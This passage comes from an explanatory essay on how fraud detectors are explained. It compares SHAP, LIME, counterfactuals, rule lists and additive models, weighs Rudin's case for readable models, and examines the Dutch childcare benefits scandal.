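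For inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, step 4 chooses the numbers *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on that minimise

Σ weight × (detector's score − *a* − *b*₁*x*₁ − *b*₂*x*₂ − …)²

where the sum runs over the copies.

For the flagged card payment, there are only four possible copies. Suppose the original has a weight of 1 and each changed field halves the weight. The best fit is then about

score = 0.44 + 0.33 × *c* − 0.33 × *p*

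where, as before, *c* is 1 if the card is abroad and *p* is 1 if the phone is abroad. The two coefficients are equally large, so the analyst can see that a card abroad raises the score and a phone abroad lowers it. This is a better description of the mismatch than SHAP gives with a purchase at home as its baseline.

But the formula gives the flagged payment 0.78, while the network gives it 1. The coefficients also depend on how much weight a copy loses for each changed field. If each change cuts the weight to a tenth, they grow to 0.82 and −0.82. If all four copies count equally, both shrink to 0.

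A bank could display the gap between 0.78 and 1 beside the explanation as a useful warning. Psychoula and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in fraud data with many categorical fields, such as card type. LIME also chooses its copies at random, so two runs can give different lists. To deal with this in their experiment with a deployed fraud detector, described in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) fixed the random seed and made 5,000 copies for each explanation. Fixing the seed makes the list repeatable, but the list can still be wrong.

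Explanation methods can even differ on whether an input raises or lowers the score. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) compares LIME with a new method, LINEX, on a large financial institution's invoice-fraud detector. A low value of one input, an indicator called CPI, implies high risk. As expected, LINEX gave CPI a negative coefficient for most invoices, but LIME gave it a positive one for many. An investigator who relied on LIME could think that a low CPI had lowered a supplier's risk score.

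The expected sign makes LINEX's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't prove the explanation is faithful. The detector might have learned the wrong relationship for some invoices, in which case LIME's odd sign would have exposed a real fault. The institution could check by slightly changing the CPI on those invoices and scoring them again.

### What would have had to differ

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have removed the flag. The network would have scored the flagged card payment 0 if the card had been at home, or if the phone had been abroad. The second counterfactual suggests asking the cardholder whether they are travelling without their phone.

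The idea is older than SHAP and LIME. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, an article from 1991, describes a credit network that rejects an applicant with an output of 0.3. Raising his income by 10% lifts the output to 0.6, enough for approval. Cutting his expenses by 10% lifts it only to 0.4, and owning his home instead of renting makes almost no difference. The article concludes that the main reason for the refusal is low income. That conclusion treats a 10% change in income as comparable to a 10% change in expenses, which an applicant might dispute.

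A counterfactual search normally works the same way with more fields. The program alters one or more inputs, scores each altered case, and keeps the smallest change that brings the score below the threshold. Somebody has to decide how to compare the size of different changes, for example whether moving a payment by three hours is a smaller change than reducing it by €100.

Counterfactuals can give an investigator something specific to check. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) tests a related method on a large corporation's invoices, which a team had labelled low, medium or high risk. One explanation was that the risk would have been somewhat lower if the supplier had been registered in the company's supplier file and with Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that issues identification numbers to businesses. An investigator can look up both registrations and ask the supplier why they are missing.

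Anyone with access to the detector can also easily test whether a counterfactual is faithful by scoring the altered case. If the score still passes the threshold, the explanation is wrong. But the investigator may learn very little from a correct counterfactual. If the phone would not have been flagged at €590, its score may only have been close to the threshold, which doesn't make the last €50 suspicious.

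Some altered cases also couldn't exist. The number of purchases in the last hour affects the average spend and the time since the last purchase. A program that changes the count from four to one but leaves the other figures alone creates a payment with an impossible history. The detector's score for it may be meaningless, because no payment in the training data looked like it. LIME's copies and SHAP's fill-in values can have the same problem.

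A short rule can also explain a single flag. In *A Model Explanation System*, Turner (2016) gives the example of two in-person transactions in the USA followed by $1,700 spent in another country. His method scores a rule by subtracting the share of unflagged payments that satisfy it from the share of flagged payments that do. If "at least four purchases in an hour" is true of 70% of flagged payments and 5% of the others, the rule scores 0.65. A rule that matched the detector perfectly would score 1.

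This rating helps to identify vague rules, but it can be too low for precise ones. "Card abroad and phone at home" is the complete reason for five of the 15 flags in the sample of 1,000 payments. It scores only 0.33 because it doesn't cover the other ten flags, where the card is at home and the phone is abroad. "Card abroad" scores almost as much, 0.29, although 45 of the 50 payments that satisfy it have no flag.

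Turner also applied his method to a credit-scoring model. For 99% of the test cases, the chosen explanation concerned either credit history or the state of the applicant's current account. But a model restricted to those two features disagreed with the full model on 22.4% of the cases. So an explanation can give the best short reason and still omit factors that change many decisions.

### How far the explainers disagree

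In their experiment, Jesus and colleagues applied three explainers to an online retailer's fraud detector, which could draw on 111 features. The explainers were SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for detectors made of decision trees. Each one listed the six features that contributed most to a payment's score.

Across the experiment, LIME's lists drew on only 34 of the 111 features, while SHAP's drew on 89 and TreeInterpreter's on 107. For the same payment, two lists often had only a few features in common:

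| Explainers | Average overlap | Features shared out of six |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% | 1.4 |

Two lists chosen at random would share about 5% of their features, so the explainers picked up some of the same information. The overlap may also understate their agreement. If one list contains "purchases in the last hour" and another "purchases in the last two hours", an analyst would probably consider them the same reason, but the calculation counts them as different.

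An analyst who switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter would usually find four or five new reasons for an unchanged score. LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's. A reason that appears on nine flags out of ten doesn't help the analyst much in telling one flag from another, but it could still be faithful to the detector if the detector relies on that feature nearly every time.

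FICO found similar disagreement when it compared LIME with Reason Reporter, the part of Falcon that uses the bin method. According to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, the two gave the same top three reasons in 11% of the high-scoring cases studied and shared two of the three in 53%. In one case, LIME's main reason was the rate of declined PINs, although the card had no PIN declines. FICO concluded that its own method was superior.

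FICO was judging its own product, and it doesn't give the number of cases. Its PIN example is a fair criticism of LIME, but it doesn't mean that LIME misread the detector. The score may have been so sensitive to PIN declines that a single one would have changed it sharply. LIME would then have been right about the detector, but PIN declines would still be a poor reason for a high score on a card that had none. FICO's experts could judge whether the reasons made sense for each case, but they would have needed to test the network further to see which reasons had caused the score.

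The disagreement can arise even without approximation or random sampling. One of the methods at Achmea follows a case down each decision tree and records how the share of frauds changes at every split. Suppose the 15 mismatches in the invented sample were all frauds, and a tree splits first on the card and then on the phone. For the flagged payment, the share of frauds rises from 1.5% to 10% after the card split and to 100% after the phone split, so the method credits the card with 8.5 percentage points and the phone with 90.

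If another tree tests the phone first, the share falls to 0.5% and then rises to 100%, so the phone gets −1 point and the card about 99.5. The two trees classify every payment identically, but the main reason differs between their explanations. Averaging the two orders gives 54 points for the card and 44.5 for the phone, the same as the last row of the Shapley table.

Collaris and colleagues combined this method with two others. One was partial dependence, which plots how the score changes as a single input varies. FICO later used the same idea in a patent, as Fahner and Zoldi (2021) describe in *Fast automatic explanation of scored observations*. The other method extracted short rules that described the detector's behaviour around one case. The detector consisted of 100 random forests of 500 trees each, trained on about 40,000 policies, of which only 129 were labelled fraudulent.

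The three methods identified different features as important. Most of the partial-dependence curves were almost flat, because no single feature had much effect by itself and the detector relied on combinations. An investigator who saw only those curves might have concluded that nothing in particular had raised the score.

Five fraud experts reviewed the explanations and were generally very positive. Neither they nor the insurer's data scientists questioned the explanations, even when the researchers tried to provoke doubts. The explanations reflected only correlations that the detector had found, but the fraud experts mistook them for causes. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were faithful to the detector.

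Judging which explainer is right is hard without an independent answer to compare them with. Psychoula and colleagues used the ten most important features of a logistic regression as a benchmark; LIME agreed with seven of them and SHAP with eight. But logistic regression is a different model, and its overall weights need not match how another detector scored one payment. A more direct test would change the features on each explainer's list and measure how far the score falls. It should change them together as well as separately, or it will miss interactions like the one between card and phone.

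### Summaries written by language models

Language models can turn a case file into a short account that is easier to read than a list of numbers. The anti-money-laundering system in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, for example, gives its model the evidence it has gathered on each alert. For the €640 phone, a summary might read, "The customer placed four orders within an hour, compared with about one a day normally. The phone is going to a new address." An investigator could check both statements in a minute.

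Both statements in the summary could be true and still not explain the score. If the detector has no input for the delivery address, the address played no part in the flag. The model that wrote the summary may have included it because new addresses are a familiar sign of fraud. The address may still be the most useful evidence in the summary, but the investigator shouldn't treat it as confirmation of the flag, because the detector had no information about it.

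A bank can give the model the detector's reason codes or SHAP values to write up. Even if the model repeats them correctly, its account is only as faithful to the detector as they are. If the baseline is a purchase at home, SHAP gives the phone a value of 0 for the flagged card payment. An accurate summary of those values would leave out the phone, so the analyst would read a clear explanation that omits half of the reason for the flag.

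Checking a summary against the case file tests only part of what an investigator needs to know. If four of five statements match the file, the summary is 80% accurate about the file, but this percentage doesn't measure how well it explains the detector. To test that, engineers need to change the facts the summary gives as reasons and score the payment again. Suppose the summary says a phone purchase was flagged because of a new address. If the purchase still scores 0.91 with the customer's usual address, the new address wasn't what raised the flag.

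The same test works when a language model is also the detector, as in SR-Fraud, where the model rates each payment from 1 to 5. The model's written reason for a rating is more generated text, not a record of the calculation behind it. Engineers can remove the fact the model cited from the input and ask for a new rating. They should collect several ratings with the fact and several without it, because a language model can give different ratings to the same payment.

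## Detectors built to be readable, and whether they catch less fraud

A readable model is simple enough for investigators to follow its calculation directly. They do not need a second program to explain it, so there is no separate explanation to test against the detector. However, a simple detector may miss fraud that a more complicated one would catch.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts from the premise that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the detector. If it reproduced everything the detector computes, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the detector on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and an investigator can't tell which those are. An explanation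 can also reach the same answers from different inputs, so even close agreement doesn't prove that it describes the detector's reasons.

This premise counts strongly against explanations that claim to summarise a whole detector, but less against a modest claim about one payment. For example, "The network would have cleared this payment if the phone had been abroad" can be exactly true even if nobody can read the network.

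Rudin's second premise is that readable models often match opaque ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved the predictions significantly. Reading a model can also expose faults like the condition about 50-year sicknesses at Achmea.

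She concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. One of her proposals would forbid black boxes for certain decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She accepts that some field might need a black box, but says she hasn't found such a field in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk.

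The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If readable models caught half as much fraud as opaque ones, many banks would reasonably accept imperfect explanations.

### Why fraud might be an exception

Small differences in detection are worth a lot of money to a large bank. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European bank that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day, about 0.08% of them fraudulent. That is about 3,360 frauds a day, so raising the detection rate by one percentage point would catch about 34 more. If each were worth €250 (an invented figure), the bank would save about €3 million a year.

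Fraudsters also adapt, which gives banks a reason to hide how their detectors work. Rudin doubts that secrecy is the right protection, arguing that publishing a credit-score formula does no harm if people can raise their scores only by becoming more creditworthy. This argument doesn't apply well to fraud, because a thief who learns that a rule covers cards less than 30 days old can wait until day 31 and commit the same fraud. But a bank can show its investigators a readable model without publishing it, so the risk of gaming is a reason to keep the model from outsiders, not to use a black box.

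The evidence of fraud may also be spread over a long sequence of payments or a network of accounts. A large neural network can search these directly, while a readable model usually needs an engineer to turn them into inputs first. Engineers can often do this with an input that anyone can understand, such as the number of accounts that share a device. The readable model is at a disadvantage when nobody has thought of the right input.

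### Rule lists and points tables

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program checks in order, and the first rule that matches decides the case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts rule lists with rule sets and points tables, which have no order. An investigator who sees that the third rule in a list raised a flag also knows that the first two didn't apply.

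Rudin's group developed CORELS, a program that finds the best possible short list instead of adding one promising rule after another. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that engineers will give up to have one rule fewer. This goal needs changing for fraud. With λ at 0.01, each rule must reduce the errors by at least one percentage point. If only 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, even catching every fraud would reduce them by only a tenth of that, so no rule can earn its place.

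In *RIFF*, Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024) use a goal that suits fraud better. Their program grows decision trees and turns the path to each end point into a candidate rule. It picks the rule whose flags are most often right, sets aside the payments that rule covers, and repeats until the chosen rules together flag 1% of honest payments.

A points table adds up points for the conditions a case meets. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, derived one from a formula fitted to e-commerce data:

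| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Many users share the IP address | 5 |
| Many users share the device | 2 |
| The sex indicator is 1 | 1 |
| The purchase value is low | 1 |

The table flags a case that scores at least 8 of the 9 points. A shared address and a shared device give 7, so one more condition is enough. If two customers each have a shared address, a shared device and large purchases, the table flags only the one whose sex indicator is 1. A manager can see within a minute that the flag depends on sex, and object.

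The original formula gave sex very little weight, with an exponent of 0.01 compared with 0.56 for the shared address. On a five-point scale that comes to 0.09 points, which would round to zero, but the method assigns at least one point to every condition it keeps. So although the table shows exactly how it reaches its own decisions, it gives sex far more weight than the formula did.

### Reading a score off an additive model

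An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, write it in this form:

total = *b* + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *b* is a starting value, each *fⱼ* is the curve for one input, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a grid of values for a pair of inputs. Training cycles through the inputs many times, making a small correction to one curve at a time. For fraud detection, the function 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a score, as in Wu's networks.

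An invented model might score the €640 phone like this:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 |
| Fourth purchase within an hour | +3.4 |
| Time is 2:00 | +1.2 |
| Amount is €640 | +0.3 |
| Customer for nine years | −0.4 |
| Electronics shop at 2:00 (a pair) | +1.8 |
| Total | +2.3 |

A total of 2.3 gives a score of 0.91. The numbers in the table are the detector's own calculation, so they don't depend on a baseline or random sample, unlike SHAP and LIME explanations.

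The analyst can also use them to allow for something the detector doesn't know. Suppose the cardholder explains that he made several purchases in an hour because he was buying presents. A single purchase would have contributed 0, so the analyst can take out the 3.4. That lowers the total to −1.1 and the score to about 0.25, well below the bank's threshold of 0.85. Rudin makes a similar point about judges, who have to combine a risk score with facts it leaves out and can't easily do so when the score is a black box.

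Pairs of inputs matter in fraud detection because a four-cell grid can represent a mismatch between card and phone, which no sum of separate curves can do. The model still misses a pattern that depends on three inputs together unless an engineer builds a column for it. It can also split the credit for a pattern between similar inputs, such as purchases in the last hour and in the last two hours, so that neither looks important.

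### What the comparisons found

A fair comparison fixes the false-positive rate (the share of honest payments flagged) and then measures recall (the share of fraud caught). Two studies by researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, did this with LightGBM as the opaque detector. LightGBM adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Martins and colleagues compared it with short rule sets, and Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, compared it with a neural network that bases its score on named concepts, such as "suspicious delivery".

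| Study | Data | Fraud rate | False-positive rate | Recall, LightGBM | Recall, readable detector | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martins and colleagues | 1 million synthetic bank-account cases | 1% | 1% | 25.2% | 18.4% | 6.8 |
| Martins and colleagues | 3.5 million real transactions | 7% | 1% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 14.9 |
| Bento and colleagues | 5.5 million online retail transactions | 2% | 5% | 68.3% | 60.6% | 7.7 |

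These losses are large. On the real transactions in the second row, a bank that chose the rules would miss 149 more of every 1,000 frauds. A sum of a few small trees did slightly better than the rules, at 39.4%, but much worse than LightGBM.

The learned rules compare much better with rules written by people. The private data came with 13 rules tuned by data scientists, which caught 15.8% of the fraud. The learned sets averaged between three and four rules and caught 38.2%. A company that relied on those 13 rules could therefore catch more than twice as much fraud with fewer rules to read.

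Rudin could fairly object to the choice of interpretable models in these tests. She criticizes comparisons between the newest black box and CART, a tree-growing method from 1984, and the rules in the first row of the table came from CART. Martins and colleagues also built their rules from samples of the training data. On a small set of credit-card defaults, which is closer to the problems Rudin has worked on, their rules beat LightGBM by 13.9% to 8.4%.

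Additive models have done better, though on weaker evidence. Fazel and colleagues compared one with XGBoost, an opaque model that works much like LightGBM, using 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. The additive model caught 76.3% of the fraud, and 91.7% of its flags were correct. XGBoost caught 82.2% of the fraud, and 80.6% of its flags were correct. Scaled to the whole data set, XGBoost would catch about 29 more frauds but also raise about 63 more false positives.

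The two detectors had different false-positive rates, so the difference may only reflect their different thresholds. The additive model had also selected the 18 inputs that both used. In an earlier round with all 30 inputs, the additive model was slightly ahead on both measures, with a recall of 75.5% against 73.6%. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of about 110 frauds, of which the additive model would have caught two more.

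The model's reasons were useless to an investigator because the data's publishers had replaced 28 of the 30 inputs with anonymous combinations of the original fields. For one fraud with a score of 0.927, the largest reason was that V14, one of these anonymous inputs, had a value of −3.46. The study shows only that an additive model can compete on this data.

Lumadjeng and colleagues tested their formula on the same payments and found that it worked almost as well with three of the anonymous inputs as with all 30. They measured precision (the share of flags that are right), averaged over all levels of recall (the share of fraud caught). The full formula scored 0.677 and the three-input version 0.675, but a points table scored 0.018. On the e-commerce data, where 9.4% of cases were fraud and the inputs had names, the full formula scored 0.647 and the table 0.333. A version that kept the exact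 values but gave every input equal weight scored 0.639.

The loss therefore came mainly from turning amounts and counts into yes-or-no conditions. The team always set the cut-off at the median, so a table with better cut-offs should lose less. Because the team didn't test an opaque detector, these figures measure only the loss from simplifying a formula and can't show how much would be lost by giving up a black box.

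Opaque detectors don't always score higher than readable ones. On card data with 3.49% fraud, Psychoula and colleagues reported a recall of 0.58 for a neural network and 0.74 for a single decision tree, with similar precision. Both recall figures appear to be averages over fraudulent and honest payments, so they don't give the share of fraud caught. The team used only 24 of the 433 inputs, chosen mainly because they had some description.

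Some published accuracy gaps between opaque and readable models deserve little weight. *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods* (2025) reports 99% accuracy for a combination of three opaque models and 61% for logistic regression. Its other figures imply that about half the test cases were fraud, so the 38-point gap is weak evidence of how the models would compare at a bank where one case in a thousand is fraud.

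The evidence so far supports Rudin's view more strongly for additive models than for short rules. The most useful missing test would compare an additive model with LightGBM at the same false-positive rate, on millions of recent payments with named inputs.

### Mixing readable and opaque detectors

A bank can use an opaque detector to block payments quickly and a readable one for payments that analysts review. The European bank with 4.2 million daily payments has 200 milliseconds to score each one. Its XGBoost model blocks some suspicious payments automatically and sends others to analysts. The bank could keep that model for blocking and run an additive model on the review queue, where a few extra seconds would do no harm.

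When the two models disagree, the additive model's reasons don't explain the flag. If XGBoost scores a payment 0.70 and the additive model scores it 0.10, for example, the reasons explain only the low score. Such payments may include the frauds the bank kept XGBoost to catch, so analysts would have the least help with XGBoost's most useful flags. The automatic blocks, which affect customers immediately, also have no readable reason under this arrangement.

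Bento and colleagues keep LightGBM and train a separate network to imitate its scores using named concepts, such as "suspicious device". On the payments that most needed explaining, the network's scores differed from LightGBM's by about 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection doesn't suffer, because LightGBM still makes the decision, but the explanation is again only approximate. The concepts are also predictions, so the network can wrongly label a device suspicious.

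Another option is to let a readable model decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) hands over the branches where a tree performs badly. The reasons for the tree's own decisions are exact. But in fraud work the tree might mostly clear ordinary purchases, which nobody needs explained, and leave the doubtful ones to the black box.

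Rules can also run before the model, as in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021), where LightGBM filters the alerts that rules raise. The filter kept close to 80% of the suspicious cases while removing 80% of the false positives. Investigators can still read the rule behind each alert that reaches them, but they can't see why LightGBM let it through.

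### Networks with hidden units that people can name

Engineers can also restrict a neural network so that people can interpret its parts. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) grouped related inputs into meaningful subscales and combined those into an overall risk. They report that the model was as accurate as other neural networks, though for credit risk rather than fraud.

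FICO limits the inputs each hidden unit can use. Zoldi's *Explaining “Black Box” Neural Networks* describes a procedure that replaces any unit too complicated to interpret with a further layer of simpler ones, and repeats this until people can interpret every unit. Zoldi and Nalborski (2025), in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, allow each unit only two inputs and let only a few units, such as three or four, contribute to any one score. An analyst can then read a few named reasons instead of hundreds of small contributions.

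However, limiting each unit to two inputs doesn't guarantee that it will have a helpful name. Both versions of the card-and-phone network meet that limit, but only one has a unit that an engineer could name "card abroad without the phone".

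## What investigators lose when a flag comes without a reason

A readable model helps an investigator only if somebody shows her how it reached its score. The Dutch tax administration had a model that it could print as a table of points, but the officials who checked its selections never saw the table. How much they lost depends on what a reason is for. The usual argument that investigators need one goes like this:

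1. Most flags are false, so somebody has to test each one.
2. To test a flag, an investigator needs an idea of what might be wrong with the case.
3. A bare score gives her no such idea.
4. She can get one from the raw record, but only by spending time on it.
5. So she needs a reason with the flag.

### Testing the argument

Most flags on card payments are false because fraud is so rare. Other queues may contain more fraud, but even if half the flags were right, the investigator would still have to find out which ones.

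An investigator may not always need an idea of what might be wrong. An analyst can test a flagged phone purchase by calling the cardholder and asking whether he made it. This works whether the thief copied the card or bought its number online. It doesn't work when the person on the line is the suspect, as in many insurance and benefit cases. It also fails when a fraudster has tricked the customer into making the payment himself, because the customer will truthfully say yes.

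Without a theory of what is wrong, an official can also check a flagged benefit application against every legal requirement. But a thorough check often finds a fault in an honest file. Suppose there are 30 requirements and an honest applicant has a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. An official who knows that software picked the file as risky may easily mistake a missing signature for the problem the software detected.

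An investigator can still use a bare score to decide which cases to check first. If the bank runs separate models for stolen cards and hijacked accounts, she also has a rough reason for the flag, because she knows which model raised it. She doesn't have that clue when a single score covers every kind of fraud.

The time a reason saves matters more in some jobs than in others. Suppose a flag has eight possible explanations, only one of them right, and each takes two minutes to check. An analyst who tries them in random order needs 4.5 checks on average, or nine minutes. A reason that pointed to the right one would cut this to two minutes. Saving seven minutes matters a great deal to an analyst with five minutes for each payment, but very little to an insurance investigator who will spend three weeks on a claim.

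When the customer is honest, all eight explanations are wrong, and ruling them out takes 16 minutes. A reason shortens this only if the analyst can stop after finding an innocent explanation for it. Stopping there is risky when the reason is incomplete. An analyst who sees "card used abroad" and learns that the customer is on holiday might clear the payment, even though the detector flagged it because his phone was still at home.

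The conclusion is therefore a little too strong. The investigator needs something that suggests what to check, and similar past cases or a colleague's note could also do this. For some tasks, though, she needs to know what raised the score.

### Two payments with the same score

Suppose a bank's detector gives the same score, 0.91, to two payments, each for a €640 phone. Just before the first, somebody used the card for three payments of less than €1, which suggests a thief testing a stolen card number. The analyst should call the cardholder. On the morning of the second, somebody changed the phone number on the customer's file, which suggests a thief has taken over the account. Calling the new number might reach the thief, who would confirm the purchase, so the analyst should call the customer's old number.

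With only the two scores, she would probably call the number on file both times. She might notice the change if she read the whole customer record, but with the reason she would have gone straight to it.

### Clearing, asking and recording

Reasons also help investigators clear innocent people. Suppose an insurer's detector flags a burglary claim because the policyholder increased her cover two weeks before the burglary. If the investigator knows this, he can ask her why, and a jeweller's invoice showing that she bought an engagement ring the day before the increase would answer the suspicion. Without the reason, he could check the broken lock and the police report, find both in order, and still not know whether he had dealt with whatever raised the score.

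The reason also gives the investigator a specific question to ask the policyholder. "Why did you increase your cover on 3 May?" is much easier for an honest person to answer than "Is there anything you'd like to tell us about your claim?" A specific question can also help a dishonest person, because she learns which fact she has to explain away, so the investigator may want to ask for the invoices before he mentions the date.

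The investigator then has to write up the case. Apart from any legal duty to give reasons, a colleague who takes over the file needs to understand what he did. A note that reads "Score 0.91, cleared" gives her nothing to assess, while "Cover increased 14 days before the burglary; invoice for ring seen" lets her agree, object or look for something he missed. If he refuses the claim, the file needs evidence for the refusal, which a copied reason code doesn't provide.

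### Noticing faults and new frauds

A faulty detector is hard to notice when even a working one raises mostly false flags. Suppose 7.4% of a working detector's flags are right, as in the invented bank at the start. Ten flags in a row will then all be false about 46% of the time (0.926¹⁰), so an analyst who sees this has no reason to suspect a fault.

Suppose an update to the bank's app makes every customer's phone look like a new device. If each of those ten flags came with the reason "new device", which normally appears on 5% of flags, the analyst would know at once that something had changed. The chance of ten independent flags all having that reason is about one in ten trillion. A change in customers' behaviour could also cause this, but either way she could report a specific pattern to the engineers.

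Reasons can also help investigators recognise a new kind of fraud. Suppose thieves return stolen goods and have the refunds paid to a different card. The detector learns the pattern from a few early cases, and six investigators each confirm one more fraud. Without reasons, each might treat her case as a one-off. If all six flags carry the reason "refund to a card not used for the purchase", somebody can connect the cases, write a rule and search last month's refunds for others.

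For both purposes, the reason shown has to be what actually led the detector to flag the case. If the screen listed a large amount in one case and a late hour in the next, the analyst wouldn't notice that the new devices had caused all ten flags.

### The sniffer-dog objection

A sniffer dog can't explain why it sat down beside a suitcase, but it is still useful to customs officers because they can open the suitcase and use what they find as evidence. On this view, a fraud detector only has to choose cases worth searching, and people who ask it for reasons misunderstand its job.

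This is a good objection where checking is quick and conclusive. If a bank can text cardholders to ask whether they made a payment, it loses little by not knowing why the payment was flagged. At the rates above, it would bother about 12 honest customers for each fraud it caught, which many banks would accept.

The comparison is weaker for insurance and benefits. A dog's signal contains more information than a bare score, because the officer knows which suitcase to open and which substances the dog is trained to find. An official with a flagged benefit application may have to search years of records without knowing what to look for. Fraud also depends on intent, which she can't establish by opening a file.

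Checking flags can also do harm. If a benefits office withholds payment for two months while it checks each flag, those 12 honest families lose two months' income for every fraud it finds. The office then has a strong reason to keep its checks as narrow as possible, but it can't do so if nobody knows what raised the flag.

### When a reason misleads

A reason can also anchor an investigator, giving the first thing she is told too much influence on her judgement. If the screen shows "four purchases within an hour", she may ask only about those purchases, accept a sensible answer and overlook that the goods were delivered to an empty house.

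An investigator may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a detector flags a payment because the delivery address is new, but the flag doesn't include that reason. She checks the customer's record, sees that the address is new, and feels more confident that the payment is fraudulent. But the detector already used the address to compute the score. If payments with this score are fraudulent 7.4% of the time, confirming the address leaves the chance at 7.4%. Only evidence the score didn't take into account, such as the cardholder's answer about the payment, should change it.

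Leaving out the reason doesn't prevent anchoring, because a score of 0.91 can also anchor an investigator, especially if she reads it as a 91% chance of fraud. A bank or insurer could ask her to form a view from the record before showing her the score or the reason. This takes the reading time that reasons are supposed to save, so it makes more sense for a large insurance claim than for a €20 payment. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly explanations influence investigators in practice.

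The objection supports showing reasons carefully, for instance alongside the strongest fact in the customer's favour. It gives less support to hiding everything from the investigator, as the Dutch benefits office did.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authorities demanded repayments that easily reached tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

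From 2013, the Dutch authorities used a model to decide which applications their staff should check by hand. Engineers had trained it on correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1, and each month staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in 2020.

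The sources agree that those staff received no reasons. Amnesty International reports that officials had no information about why an application had scored highly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that they couldn't see which indicators had produced the score, and the tax administration confirmed this in writing. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, adds that they didn't know the score either. They knew only that the file needed checking.

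The model that Amnesty International calls a black box was opaque to the officials because of what their employer chose to show them, and a simpler model wouldn't have solved that. The data protection authority obtained eight of the model's scorecards and could read them. In the card for May 2018, nationality scored 8 points for the code 1 and for missing or unknown values, and −1 for the code 0. A reader would need to know what the codes meant, but the office could have explained them in a sentence.

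Officials saw neither the score nor the reasons, which might have protected them from anchoring if they had been free to conclude that nothing much was wrong. Instead, they checked each application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if they found an inaccuracy. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the office wrongly corrected the benefit if a parent didn't send the documents or the office failed to record them properly. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment.

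The penalties made a broad search dangerous. According to a follow-up letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), until the end of 2019 an official could stop and reclaim a childcare benefit because some information was missing or the parent hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution. The same model also selected housing benefit applications for review. Between 2014 and 2019, staff reviewed about 79,000 people it had selected across the two benefits.

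These checks could have been narrower if the flags had come with reasons. The ministry's 2021 letter describes a planned successor that selects applications with a specific oddity, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the tenant doesn't know which figure to enter. The official would know why the system selected the application, tell the tenant, and ask about the rent instead of searching the whole file for faults. In September 2021, the office decided to try this on 500 housing benefit applications.

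The model also rated applicants without Dutch nationality as higher risk until October 2018, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed from the scorecards. The authority judged this discriminatory and, as Nextens reports, fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. If the flags had come with reasons, officials might have noticed nationality on one file after another and objected years earlier.

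She might not have, though. Amnesty International describes how officials who suspected 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. People who considered that reasonable would probably not have been shocked to see nationality listed on a scorecard.

The reason for a single flag can also make discrimination look harmless. According to the ministry's 2022 letter, the selected people differed from other recipients on many indicators at once, so changing one indicator would probably not have moved a selected person out of the highest-risk group. An official could therefore show, in case after case, that nationality alone hadn't decided the selection. Yet the extra points for nationality still pushed some people over the line, and somebody had to compare groups to see that this meant more checks on foreign nationals across thousands of applications.

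The ministry admitted in its 2021 letter that the office hadn't thought enough about the model's output as a whole until late 2019. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, people without Dutch nationality, people without a partner and families with incomes below €20,000 were all overrepresented.

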